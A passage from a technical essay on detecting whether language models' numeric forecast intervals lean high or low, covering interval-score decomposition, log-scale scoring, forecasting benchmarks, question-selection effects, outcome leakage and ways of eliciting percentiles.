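| Too high by a factor of 1.3 | 288 | 26.2 | 8.0 | 12.1 | 6.1 |
| Too low by a factor of 1.3 | 289 | 25.6 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 18.9 |

The split shows the correct direction of both leans. But the correct forecast also has more than twice as much underprediction as overprediction, because high outcomes lie further from the median than low ones. An evaluator who expected the two parts to be equal would wrongly conclude that a perfect forecaster leans low. For a skewed quantity, the split is most informative when compared with that of another forecast of the same outcomes, such as a simple statistical baseline, or when calculated on a logarithmic scale.

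The split can also show that two models' scores differ because of penalties for misses rather than interval width. Bracher and colleagues compared two models of seasonal influenza in the United States, with average scores of 0.25 and 0.35 percentage points. The models' intervals were about equally wide, but the weaker model had larger penalties for misses.

The labels "overprediction" and "underprediction" are easy to reverse. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* labels the formula's terms correctly, with overprediction for outcomes below the lower bound. *EpiFlow* (2026), a framework for forecasting disease from wastewater, labels that same term "under prediction". Anyone reusing published figures should check which convention the code follows, since swapped labels would make every upward skew look like a downward one.

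### What changes on a log scale

Large quantities dominate an average of interval scores, so evaluators often take the logarithm of the bounds and the outcome before applying the formula, as Qin and Andriushchenko do in QuantSightBench. The score is still proper for the same two bounds because the logarithm of a 95th percentile is the 95th percentile of the logarithm, which is not true of means.

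*Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) shows that taking the logarithm of a score, rather than of the forecasts and outcomes before scoring, makes the score improper. In the paper's simulation, overconfident models did best when scored this way. Dividing forecasts by the eventual outcome to remove units can also make a score improper.

In the lognormal example, taking logarithms removes the false sign of a lean. The correct forecast then has an overprediction and an underprediction of 0.073 each. Forecasts too high by a factor of 1.3 have an overprediction of 0.141 and an underprediction of 0.033, and forecasts too low by the same factor have the reverse. This balance depends on the quantity being symmetric on the log scale, which is only roughly true of most real quantities and far from true of some.

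On the log scale, the symmetric interval from 8 to 192 has an expected score of 3.61, compared with 2.06 for the correct interval. That makes it 75% worse, up from 17% on the original scale, where it lost because its upper bound was too low. Nearly all of the difference on the log scale comes from width, because the interval's lower bound of 8 is less than a fifth of the correct lower bound of 44.

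Using logarithms also changes how heavily high errors are penalized relative to low ones. If the outcome is 100, a forecast of 200 has twice the absolute error of a forecast of 50, but on the log scale the two errors are equal. Bosse and colleagues tested the effect on seven models that forecast COVID-19 cases and deaths in 32 European locations. Rankings for single forecasts mostly stayed the same, but rankings by average score changed considerably. One model that often overshot did better on the log scale because overshooting was penalized less. The log scale also penalized models more for missing a rise from low numbers and less for missing the fall after a peak. The choice of scale therefore partly determines whether forecasts that lean high or forecasts that lean low score worse.

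Neither the original scale nor the log scale is a neutral choice. Bracher and colleagues argue for the original scale in public health, because forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur is a worse failure than forecasting 2 when 4 occur. Bosse and colleagues want log scores to complement the usual scores rather than replace them, and using both seems right for measuring a lean too. If a lean appears on only one scale, it may come mainly from how that scale weights large quantities relative to small ones.

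When some values are zero, evaluators usually add a small constant to every forecast and outcome before taking logarithms. Bosse and colleagues add 1. By their rule of thumb, the constant makes little difference to values more than five times its size. But a very small constant causes problems. When they used 0.001, the locations with the fewest cases and deaths had the most influence on the average.

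A lower bound of zero makes an interval much wider on the log scale. If the evaluator adds 1 to each bound before taking logs, an interval from 0 to 200 is 5.3 wide, and one from 20 to 200 is only 2.3 wide. A model that habitually rounds its lower bounds down to zero will therefore get a large spread penalty, even if outcomes near zero were a real possibility. For quantities that are often negative, such as company profits, adding a small constant doesn't help, and the evaluator has to use another scale.

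### A few large misses

In the worked example, only 5% of outcomes fall above the correct interval, but their penalties make up 23% of the expected score. The average penalty for such an outcome is about 1,165 points, more than six times the interval's width. In a test of 100 questions, one extra outcome above the interval would raise the average score by about 12 points, more than a quarter of the gap between the correct and symmetric intervals. An evaluator who scored both intervals on the same independent questions would need roughly 140 questions for an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the 5% significance level.

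Quantile scores become more skewed further into the tail. Corani, Damato and colleagues (2026), in *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series*, scored a perfect forecast on 100,000 random outcomes from a bell curve and measured the skewness of the scores, which is zero for a symmetric distribution. The skewness was 1.0 for the median, 6.9 for the 95th percentile and 18.3 for the 99th. For the CRPS, which averages over all levels, it was 1.9.

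Ranking models by how often each has the better score prevents any single miss from dominating, but for extreme quantiles it favours bounds that are too close to the centre. In the worked example, the upper bound of 192 is too low, but its pinball loss at the 95% level is smaller than that of the 228 bound on 91% of questions. This is because the outcome is usually below both bounds and so nearer to 192. The average loss for 192 is still higher, at 9.4 compared with 8.6, because its loss is much larger on the other questions.

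Corani and colleagues found the same effect when they compared the true distribution with one that was 15% too narrow. On test sets of four outcomes each, the narrow forecast had the better average rank for the 90th percentile, even over 100,000 test sets. For the 99th percentile, it still ranked better with 28 outcomes per set, and the true distribution ranked better only with 100. The true distribution had the better mean score every time. Forecasting questions for language models typically have one outcome each, so counting wins by question is about as vulnerable to this problem as possible.

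They also tested two statistical models on about 30,000 series of daily product sales from the M5 forecasting competition. One, the Poisson distribution, tends to underestimate the chance of a spike in demand. For the 99.5th percentile, the Poisson model had the better average rank even with the full 28 days of test data, but the other model had the better mean score at every test length.

They recommend dividing each series' score by a measure of its usual scale, such as its average past day-to-day change, and then comparing the means of the scaled scores. They advise repeating the comparison with at least two measures of scale, although the choice never changed which model scored best in their experiments. Median scores have the same weakness as ranks, because they can also fail to reflect the rare large misses that show a bound is in the wrong place.

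## Which forecasting benchmarks can show a lean

To measure a lean, an evaluator needs the lower bound, median, upper bound, outcome, units and valence for each question. An evaluator can't tell a shifted interval from a narrow one without the median, or whether an upward lean is optimistic without the valence. The units matter because a model may answer in dollars when the question asks for billions of dollars, and counting that formatting mistake as a huge overestimate would distort any average.

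Most forecasting benchmarks use yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, so they have no interval bounds to examine. Two exceptions are QuantSightBench and the tournaments that Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs for AI systems. FermiEval and OpenEstimate also collect ranges, but for quantities that already have a value, and ForecastBench-Sim takes its questions from simulated worlds.

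### QuantSightBench

Qin and Andriushchenko built their benchmark with an automated pipeline that turned online news articles into questions. They kept those with a numerical answer that was supposed to depend on an uncertain future event. The benchmark has 1,000 questions, with resolution dates between September 2025 and January 2026. Business, finance and technology make up about a quarter of them. The smallest groups are science, health and environment, with 70 questions, and education, with 55.

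Eleven models answered in three settings. In the zero-shot setting, a model received only the question. In the second setting, it also received background text. In the third, called agentic, it could search about 320,000 news articles from January to August 2025 any number of times before answering.

In the main results, which use the agentic setting and 90% intervals, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest coverage at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. Coverage was 62.7% for GLM-4.7 and 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2. Searching helped the models with downloadable weights most. Coverage was about 86% on questions where a model made one round of searches and 65% where it made five, probably because models search more when a question is hard.

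Coverage also fell as the quantities grew. Most models covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of answers above 100,000, and several covered less than half of those. Grouping by the true answer exaggerates the decline a little, but is unlikely to explain a drop this large.

Stating the confidence level in the prompt raised coverage. GPT-5.4's coverage was 68.2% when the prompt named no level and 75.3% when it specified 90%. Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 67.0% to 73.6%. Both models' log interval scores also improved, so the better coverage outweighed the extra width. Three models that Qin and Andriushchenko tested at several levels gave wider intervals when asked for 95% than for 80%, but not by enough, and the shortfall was larger at the higher levels.

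More reasoning effort had mixed effects. This table gives the coverage of 90% intervals in the setting with background text.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | not available | 65.0% |

With 1,000 questions, each figure has a standard error of roughly 1.4 points, so Opus 4.5's seven-point gain is probably real, while GPT-5.1's small rise and fall could be noise.

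### The missing direction

None of these results shows which way the models lean. At the coverage rates above, between 209 and 385 of every 1,000 outcomes fell outside a model's interval, but Qin and Andriushchenko don't report how many were above it and how many below. They print no individual forecasts from the benchmark, so readers can't count them either. Their prompt asks for a median, but they use the midpoint of the interval as the point estimate when they analyse errors.

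Anyone with the saved answers could do the missing analysis without new model runs, by counting how many outcomes fell above each model's upper bound, below its lower bound and above its median. For the whole set, these counts would be enough to detect a moderate lean. For single topics, an evaluator would have to rely mostly on the median. At 75% coverage, the 55 education questions would yield about 14 outcomes outside the intervals, too few to detect even a four-to-one split reliably. With the medians, an evaluator would have an 80% chance of detecting a lean if about 69% of the education outcomes fell on one side. For the 258 business questions, 59% would be enough.

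The log interval score doesn't show the direction of the misses either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 68.0% coverage and a poor log interval score, and Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that its intervals were wide and still missed. That may be right, but narrow intervals with a few very distant misses would give the same two numbers. Splitting the score into width, overprediction and underprediction would show which explanation is correct and whether the forecasts lean high or low.

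Unit mistakes can produce very distant misses. An interval that is off by a factor of a thousand adds a penalty of about 138 to that question's log interval score. GPT-5.4's average was 7.32, compared with 2.06 for the correct forecast in the lognormal example. If GPT-5.4 had made 53 thousandfold unit mistakes in 1,000 questions, the penalties alone would account for its whole average. Nothing in the paper suggests that it made so many, but an evaluator should look for such answers and count them separately, because a unit mistake doesn't show optimism or pessimism.

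Someone would also have to label whether a higher number is good or bad news for each question, and the three sample questions in the paper suggest that this would take some judgment. More deaths in a plane crash are plainly bad news. A larger climate finance commitment is good news for the countries that receive it and an expense for those that pay. A larger silver deficit may please mining companies and worry manufacturers. Ideally, two people would label every question without seeing the forecasts and leave out those on which they disagree.

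### What yes-or-no questions can show

ForecastBench, from the Forecasting Research Institute, had only yes-or-no questions in mid-2026. Some came from prediction platforms such as Polymarket, and templates generated the rest from data series, including economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict.

A yes-or-no question about whether a price will rise reveals one point of a model's forecast distribution. Suppose a share costs $100 and a model gives a 60% chance that it will cost more in a month. The model's median must be above $100, but we don't know how far above, or where its 5th and 95th percentiles are. Over many such questions, an evaluator can compare the average probability of a rise with the share of prices that rose. If the average probability is 60% and only half of the prices rise, the model leans upward.

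That is a good test of where forecasts are centred, and it needs no units and no decision about logarithms. But it can't detect a problem with the bounds. In the earlier lognormal example, the correct forecaster and the one whose interval is too narrow both give a 50% chance of a value above 100, although outcomes miss the narrow interval 42% of the time. To tell them apart, an evaluator would need to ask about several thresholds for the same quantity, such as 50, 100, 150 and 200.

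The wording of the questions can also create an apparent lean. If every question asks whether something will rise, a model biased toward "yes" will seem to lean upward. Asking half of the questions about a fall would separate the two tendencies. In other question sets, "yes" doesn't always mean a higher quantity. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved "no". A model that gave each of them a 50% chance of "yes" would have overestimated how often things happen, but not necessarily quantities.

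Comparing forecast probabilities with how often the events happened can reveal bias by topic. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched the event rates but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. The study covered collective forecasts rather than those of language models, but the same comparison would work on a model's answers.

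ForecastBench's leaderboard measures accuracy, so it can't show whether forecasts tend to be too high or too low. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026, reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The comparison extrapolates from forecasts that the superforecasters made in 2024. The institute also announced questions for autumn 2026 that ask for quantiles. If these include a median and both tails, ForecastBench could become one of the better benchmarks for detecting a lean, because its templates can produce many questions about quantities with a known history.

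### How Metaculus collects and scores numeric forecasts

On Metaculus, a bot submits a whole probability distribution for each numeric question, so an evaluator can read any percentile from it. The spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, about 31% of them numeric. In one numeric question, bots forecast the average US price of regular gasoline in April 2026, which turned out to be $4.103 a gallon.

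Metaculus ran 65 of the bots. These used the same prompt with different language models, or in some cases different search tools, and generally submitted an aggregate of five forecasts. This design suits comparing leans between models, because all the bots' forecasts are checked against the same outcomes and any difference in lean can't be due to different prompts.

However, the scores don't show whether a forecast was too high or too low. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a numeric forecast's score is the logarithm of the probability density it gave to the actual outcome. Metaculus first adds a small uniform amount to every distribution so that no score can be extremely low. If we ignore that addition, forecasts in the lognormal example that are too high or too low by a factor of 1.3 lose exactly the same amount on average, 0.14 points, relative to the correct forecast.

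Each question also has a range set in advance, such as 0 to 150 aircraft deliveries. If the outcome falls outside the range, Metaculus scores only the total probability that the forecaster gave to values beyond that end. When the outcome is above the range, an evaluator can still count it as a miss on the high side if the bot's 95th percentile was inside the range. If the 95th percentile was also above the range, the forecast doesn't show its value, so the evaluator can't tell whether the outcome exceeded it.

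The range also gives a bot a strong hint about the scale of the answer, which should prevent many unit mistakes but may pull forecasts toward the middle of the range. Metaculus's system rejects any forecast that puts little or no probability inside the range, so its data exclude the worst numeric forecasts. If most of the rejected forecasts were too high, the remaining ones would understate an upward lean. Anyone measuring the lean should also ask for a record of the rejected forecasts.

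The best bots had almost caught up with professionals on accuracy by late 2026. In the spring tournament, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of ten top bots by 1.25 points per question, which could easily be chance. The bots led by 3.47 points on the 21 continuous numeric questions, after trailing by 23.2 on numeric questions in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus warns against giving such small samples much weight. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals' overall lead had shrunk to 0.26 points by the summer (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

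The spring analysis breaks these scores down by question type but includes no signed errors and no counts of outcomes above and below the bots' intervals. Metaculus says it often shares data with researchers who ask, so someone could calculate both. With roughly 90 numeric questions, counting the outcomes above and below the bots' medians would give an 80% chance of detecting a lean if about 64% of outcomes fell on one side. The professionals answered 27 of the numeric questions, so their forecasts would be a useful control. If the gasoline price surprised the professionals and the bots in the same direction, that would be little evidence about whether language models have a lean of their own.

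| Needed to measure a lean | QuantSightBench | Metaculus, spring 2026 | ForecastBench, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper bounds | Collected at 90% | Readable from the distribution | Not collected |
| Median | Collected | Readable from the distribution | Not collected |
| Outcome | A number | A number, or "beyond the range" | Yes or no |
| Units | Stated in each question's criteria | Fixed by each question | Not needed |
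| Valence | No labels reported | No labels reported | No labels reported |
| Side of misses | Not reported | Not reported | Cannot be computed |

### How the choice of questions can create a lean

Even with complete records, the choice of questions can make a perfect forecaster appear to lean. News articles are the most obvious source of this problem. Journalists are more likely to write about a record harvest or a price surge than about an ordinary month, so a pipeline that takes questions and answers from published articles will tend to select surprising outcomes.

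Suppose that outcomes in the top tenth of a perfect forecaster's distribution are three times as likely as other outcomes to become a question. Then 12.5% of the outcomes in the benchmark will exceed the upper bounds of the forecaster's 90% intervals, 4.2% will fall below the lower bounds, and about 58% will exceed the medians. The forecasts would appear to have a clear downward lean, and coverage would be only 83%. An effect this strong would account for more than half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's shortfall on QuantSightBench. Nobody has measured the effect's strength on that benchmark, and newsworthy collapses may offset newsworthy surges, but the possibility is a reason to be careful with questions that depend on an article about the result.

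ForecastBench's templates largely avoid this problem because they generate questions from data series regardless of what happens next. Metaculus also launches its questions before the outcome is known. Its question writers may choose a price because it has been rising quickly, but that is less serious because forecasters can see the rise too. Scoring a simple rule, such as "the recent trend continues", on the same questions is a useful check for any benchmark. If outcomes exceed the rule's forecasts as often as they exceed the model's, the cause is more likely to be the questions than the model.

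Leaked outcomes have the opposite effect and usually hide a lean. Suppose a model would have had 16 upper misses and 4 lower ones, mainly because it underestimated some record-breaking events. If its training data included the outcomes of ten of those events, only 6 upper misses might remain against the 4 lower ones, and the lean would seem almost gone. Famous surprises are probably the most likely to leak, because more people write about them.

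Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't reliably work. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) asked language models for economic forecasts and told them to use no knowledge from after a cutoff date except the statistics in the prompt. In one example, the prompt set the date as May 2005 and the cutoff as May 2002, gave current US interest rates, growth and inflation, and asked for the Federal Reserve's interest rate in May 2006. Kimi-K2 Instruct correctly answered 5.0%, and based its explanation on the Federal Reserve's behaviour in the 1990s. One correct answer could be luck or good reasoning, so Eliseev and Seleznev designed a test that doesn't depend on accuracy.

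One test gives the model the same statistics and the same cutoff twice, but the second time with a fake forecast date far in the future, beyond the model's release. A model that follows the cutoff instruction should give the same distribution of forecasts both times. A difference suggests that the real date prompted it to use later knowledge. A second test moves the cutoff to the original forecast date and checks whether the model benefits from knowing the general context of the period, such as policy debates, which it won't have for the real future. None of the models tested passed either test.

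QuantSightBench only tests models whose documented training cutoff is before September 2025. Eliseev and Seleznev consider a model's release date a safer cutoff, because models often know about events after their documented cutoff. By that standard, questions that resolved in autumn 2025 are not a clean test of GPT-5.4, which came out in 2026. FutureSearch, a company that evaluates AI forecasters, points out that a model trained closer to the forecast date knows the recent news better, so it can search more effectively even if no outcomes leaked.

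Some answers may have been public before the test began. Two of the three sample questions in the QuantSightBench paper seem to have answers that a model could find in the news archive. Countries agreed on the $300 billion climate finance figure in November 2024, and the Air India crash happened in June 2025. If a model finds the right number, its median equals the outcome, so it shows no error in either direction. The more such questions a benchmark contains, the smaller any lean will appear. Qin and Andriushchenko tried to filter out questions that simple recall could answer, but these examples suggest that some got through.

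A short test period can also create a lean. Suppose a common shock raises every outcome by 10% during the five months that QuantSightBench covers, and that the quantities follow the lognormal example. About 58% of outcomes would exceed the correct medians, and outcomes above the intervals would outnumber those below by more than two to one. With 1,000 questions, a sign test on the medians would give a p-value below one in 100,000, although the forecasts might be unbiased over many such periods. Adding questions from the same five months wouldn't remove this lean. The executives' apparent pessimism during the calm years before the 2008 financial crisis shows the same problem.

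More often a shock affects only some of the questions, like the oil shock in the earlier example. Metaculus reduces the weight of some questions in the bots' tournament when their outcomes may be correlated, while Qin and Andriushchenko report no such weights. When Metaculus repeated its spring ranking without the weights, the same ten bots ranked highest, and only eighth and tenth place swapped. This stability in the ranking doesn't show that a measured lean would be equally stable, because a shock that hits every bot alike barely changes their order but fully affects how many misses each bot has.

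## How to ask a language model for its bounds

Even on well-chosen questions, an ambiguous request can make a good forecaster seem biased toward optimism or pessimism. The lognormal quantity from earlier, with a median of 100 and a correct 90% interval from 44 to 228, shows how large the effect can be.

### Mean, median or most likely value

As with the commodity price earlier, "What is your forecast?" has three honest answers for this quantity: the median of 100, the mean of 113 and the most likely value of 78. The mean is exceeded by 40% of outcomes and the most likely value by 69%.

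Prompts sometimes confuse the mean with the most likely value. In *OPENESTIMATE*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of requesting a distribution, one of which requested a "best guess (mean)" but then described it as the most likely value. Suppose a model gave the most likely value, 78, and the correct standard deviation, 60. A lognormal distribution that used 78 as its mean would have a median of only 62, and 83% of actual outcomes would exceed that median. The error would be much smaller if the model were less uncertain, because the mean and the most likely value would be closer together.

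The median is the safest value to request because it is easy to check against outcomes and stays the median on a log scale. It also helps to define the median in the prompt as the value that the outcome is equally likely to be above or below.

### An interval, separate percentiles or a phrase

Psychologists often test overconfidence by asking ten general-knowledge questions and requesting a 90% interval for each answer. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) gives language models a version of this test and defines the interval as one the model is 90% sure contains the answer. That definition fixes the total probability outside the interval but not how much falls on each side, so a model could correctly give the shortest such interval, which seems to lean low in the lognormal example. Asking for the 5th and 95th percentiles removes the ambiguity by leaving 5% on each side.

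People also seem to give wider intervals when asked for each bound separately. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) summarizes two earlier results. Soll and Klayman found that people were more overconfident when they gave a single 80% interval than when they gave a lower and an upper bound separately, each at 90% confidence. Teigen and Jørgensen asked some people for only a lower bound and others for only an upper bound. Combined, these bounds formed wider intervals than those from people who gave both.

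Some researchers use the four-step method, which doesn't fix a confidence level. Experts give a realistic lowest value, a realistic highest value and a best guess, then rate their confidence that the range contains the truth. According to the abstract quoted in *How To Survey Confidence*, a blog post, 80% intervals from this method contained the answer 68.1% of the time, a clear improvement on earlier studies. But the method is a poor choice for measuring a lean because "realistic" has no stated probability. A forecaster could leave a 2% chance below the range and an 18% chance above it and still follow the instructions. With language models, naming the confidence level also improved coverage on QuantSightBench.

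A phrase like "a 1-in-10 chance of being lower than", similar to the one in the executives' survey, is as exact as a percentile and requires no knowledge of statistics. Vaguer words are riskier. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tests how language models read eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", by asking for a number between 0 and 100 for each. Suppose a prompt asks for a lower bound that the outcome is "very unlikely" to fall below and an upper bound that it is "almost certain" to fall below. If the model reads these phrases as 10% and 98%, then even if its forecasts are perfect, 10% of outcomes will fall below the interval and only 2% above it.

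### FermiEval and the truncated distribution

In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked for intervals directly. Their benchmark, FermiEval, has 500 questions for tuning methods and 500 for testing them. The questions come from Science Olympiad contests and call for a rough order of magnitude, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). The prompt asks for two whole numbers, L and U, that make 10^L to 10^U a confidence interval at a stated level. If the model's probability for a single power of ten is at or above that level, it should make L and U equal.

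The main tests used small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. On average, their 99% intervals contained the answer only 65% of the time. Asking for a higher confidence level barely helped. GPT-4o-mini's coverage was 63% for 90% intervals, 59% for 95% intervals and 64% for 99% intervals.

Epstein and colleagues propose a "perception tunnel" to explain this plateau. They assume that the model has a full distribution for the answer, but that in each query it uses only a slice of that distribution, as if the slice were the whole. The slice holds a fixed share of the probability, β, and is equally likely to start at any point that leaves room for it. Under these assumptions, coverage is β times the nominal level. If β is 0.66, coverage should be 59%, 63% and 65% at the three levels, which is close to GPT-4o-mini's actual coverage.

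The paper doesn't work out which side the misses should fall on, but its assumptions imply an answer. Write 1 − α for the nominal level, and suppose the slice starts at position I in the full distribution. The probability below the lower bound is then I + αβ/2, and the probability above the upper bound is 1 − β − I + αβ/2. Since I averages (1 − β)/2, both come to

(1 − β(1 − α)) / 2

on average. For 99% intervals with β at 0.66, that is about 17% on each side. The shape of the distribution doesn't appear in the calculation, so the account predicts equal misses above and below even for a heavily skewed quantity. This is an inference, and it holds only if the model's full distribution is correct.

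It also depends on the slice moving around evenly. A model might instead consider only the values near its most likely answer. If the slice always covered the densest 66% of the lognormal example, about 29% of outcomes would fall above the 99% interval and 6% below. Many more misses on one side than the other would therefore be evidence against the random slice, or suggest that the model's full distribution is off-centre.

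FermiEval is a weak test of the difference because the models answer in powers of ten. A lognormal quantity is symmetric on that scale, so both versions would predict an even split. The prompt also doesn't request a median, so the centre can't be checked separately.

### Point first or bounds first

A language model writes its answer in sequence, so earlier numbers can influence later ones. If it writes 100 first, it might then add and subtract 30% to get bounds of 70 and 130. In the lognormal example, 30% of outcomes would land above that interval and 24% below it, so the upper bound would look worse than the lower one.

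If the bounds come first, a model that correctly writes 44 and 228 might take their midpoint, 136, as its median, even though only 27% of outcomes would exceed it. An evaluator can check for both habits by counting how often the median is exactly halfway between the bounds.

Formal methods for questioning experts usually put the bounds before the best estimate. One is the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), in which a facilitator guides experts through a fixed series of judgments. This order is meant to keep people from anchoring on their best estimate and setting their bounds too close to it. The evidence that it helps is mixed. *Overconfidence in Estimation* (1991), by Block and Harper, found that writing down a best estimate first made people less overconfident. Soll and Klayman found that order made no difference to how often intervals contained the answer.

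In three experiments, Mandel and colleagues asked participants to estimate percentages, such as the share of an adult's bones that are in the head, and to give their best estimate either before or after the interval. The order did not affect how well calibrated the intervals were, and in eight of nine tests it had no significant effect on the accuracy of the best estimates. Order therefore probably matters less for people than the formal methods assume.

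No published test seems to have changed only the order in which a language model is asked for its estimate and bounds. For QuantSightBench, Qin and Andriushchenko asked for the lower bound, then the median, then the upper bound. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked for the value first and then the bounds, and the models' 95% intervals contained the truth only 9% to 44% of the time. Coverage was far better on QuantSightBench, but the questions and models also differed, so the order may have had no effect.

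Indirect evidence gives some reason to worry about asking for the point forecast before the bounds. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares a model's confidence in an answer presented as its own with its confidence in the same answer presented as a user's. If the overconfidence in the title extends to numbers, a model that has just given a point forecast may set its bounds too close to it. However, the study used multiple-choice questions, and reasoning models may determine all their numbers before they write the first one.

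### Fitted distributions

An evaluator can also ask for the parameters of a distribution and calculate the bounds from them. This gives every percentile at once, but the choice of distribution can determine the asymmetry in advance. A normal distribution, for example, is always symmetric. If the model in the lognormal example correctly reports a mean of 113 and a standard deviation of 60, and the evaluator fits a normal distribution, the 90% interval runs from 14 to 213. About 6.6% of outcomes fall above this interval and almost none below it, which suggests a lean toward low values, but only 40% of outcomes exceed its centre, which suggests a lean toward high values.

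This table shows what an evaluator would find if a forecaster with the same correct belief answered four different requests.

| Request | Median used | 90% interval used | Outcomes below | Outcomes above | Outcomes above the median used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles | 100 | 44 to 228 | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Bounds, then a point halfway between | 136 | 44 to 228 | 5% | 5% | 27% |
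| Mean and standard deviation, normal fitted | 113 | 14 to 213 | 0% | 6.6% | 40% |
| Most likely value, treated as a mean, and standard deviation, lognormal fitted | 62 | 20 to 190 | 0.1% | 10% | 83% |

OpenEstimate is the most detailed test of this approach. Renda and colleagues asked models for 178 statistics they were unlikely to have memorized, such as the average weight of US adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. They took 43 from job listings on Glassdoor, 61 from PitchBook's data on company finance and 74 from NHANES, a US health survey.

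Renda and colleagues tested six models: GPT-4o, o3-mini, o4-mini, Qwen3-235B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. A model had to choose a normal, lognormal or beta distribution for each statistic. It then gave either the distribution's parameters, five percentiles, or a mean and standard deviation. They compared these formats on GPT-4o and o4-mini and found no consequential difference in accuracy or calibration.

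They compared the models' estimates with ones based on a few randomly drawn records, and concluded that a model's distribution was about as informative as five records. o4-mini's estimate was closer to the truth than an estimate from five records 37% of the time on Glassdoor, 51% on PitchBook and 74% on NHANES. Against estimates from 30 records, it was closer 9%, 51% and 38% of the time.

The three permitted distributions can express only some kinds of skew. A lognormal always has its longer tail on the high side and is always symmetric on the log scale. A beta distribution can skew either way but only covers values between 0 and 1. None of the three can give a dollar amount or a percentage growth rate a longer tail on the low side, so the asymmetry index for these quantities would mostly reflect which distribution the model chose. Asking for five percentiles doesn't solve this if the evaluator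 then fits one of the three distributions to them.

Examples in the prompt could also influence the shape of the intervals. In the five-percentile version, the lognormal example is a home price with a median of $420,000 and a 90% interval from $280,000 to $680,000. Its asymmetry index is +0.30, and a model that copied those proportions would score +0.30 on every question.

OpenEstimate found that models' estimates tended to be too high. For every family of models, the truth fell in the lowest quarter of the stated distribution more than 25% of the time. On PitchBook, too many true values also fell in the highest quarter, which is a sign of overconfidence. A badly chosen distribution could explain only a little of the excess in the lowest quarter. Fitting a normal distribution to the lognormal example would put 26% of outcomes there instead of 25%.

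Hobor and colleagues found the opposite tendency in the same health survey. They asked what percentage of people had various conditions or habits, and the models' median answer was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%. OpenEstimate's health questions were largely about averages, such as weight and cholesterol, so both results can be right. Together they show that even health is too broad a topic for estimates to skew in only one direction.

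*LEAP*, a forecasting method by Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), hides asymmetry more completely. A model reads each piece of evidence separately, and a formula combines the results into a normal distribution, so every interval is symmetric even if the model would have given a skewed one. When the starting distribution comes from past data, the method also discards any figure more than four standard deviations from that distribution's mean. With a mean of 113 and a standard deviation of 60, it discards figures above about 355. The lower cutoff is negative, so for a positive quantity the rule can discard only high figures.

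A histogram doesn't require choosing a distribution. In his dissertation on overconfidence, Haran divided the whole range of possible values into bins and asked people for the probability of each, which reduced overconfidence and sometimes eliminated it. *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (Pitcan, 2026) reports that Goldstein and Rothschild found statistics calculated from people's complete distributions to be more accurate than statistics people gave directly. However, the evaluator has to choose the bins. If most of them are above the likely outcome, a forecaster who spreads probability across all of them will seem to lean high.

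### Many sampled answers

An evaluator can also ask the model for a single number many times and use the 5th and 95th percentiles of the answers as bounds. This seems to avoid any assumption about the distribution's shape, but it works only if the answers vary as much as the model's uncertainty warrants.

A language model's repeated answers often don't match the distribution it describes. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o 200 times to choose between two options with probabilities of 70% and 30%. It chose the first every time. When they asked it to describe the distribution in one answer, it gave 70% and 30%. Across five such tasks, the descriptions misplaced about 3% of the probability, while every method of drawing one answer at a time misplaced at least 43%. They also compared three open models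 with their versions before instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, and found that the tuned version was worse at sampling in all three cases.

For a skewed quantity, this could bias the interval to one side as well as narrow it. If a model always answered with its most likely value, every sample in the lognormal example would be 78, and 69% of outcomes would exceed the upper bound. Forecasting a price is a different task from imitating a random draw, and the answers may vary more if the model searches or reasons differently each time. But the spread would then measure how consistent the model's answers are, which isn't the same as how uncertain it should be.

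Sampling settings also affect the bounds. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) gives a model a series of past values and lets it continue the numbers ten times. Ten samples are enough to estimate the CRPS but not to locate the 5th percentile reliably, because the lowest of ten independent draws is at about the 9th percentile on average. The study also uses a common setting that restricts each step to the most likely options that together account for 90% of the probability. This may trim a long, thin tail more than a short one, which would lower the upper bound for a quantity like the lognormal example.

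*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports that extra training made all 12 models tested better at sampling from specified distributions, even when the prompts were worded differently. However, this training doesn't make a model's estimates of prices or populations more accurate.

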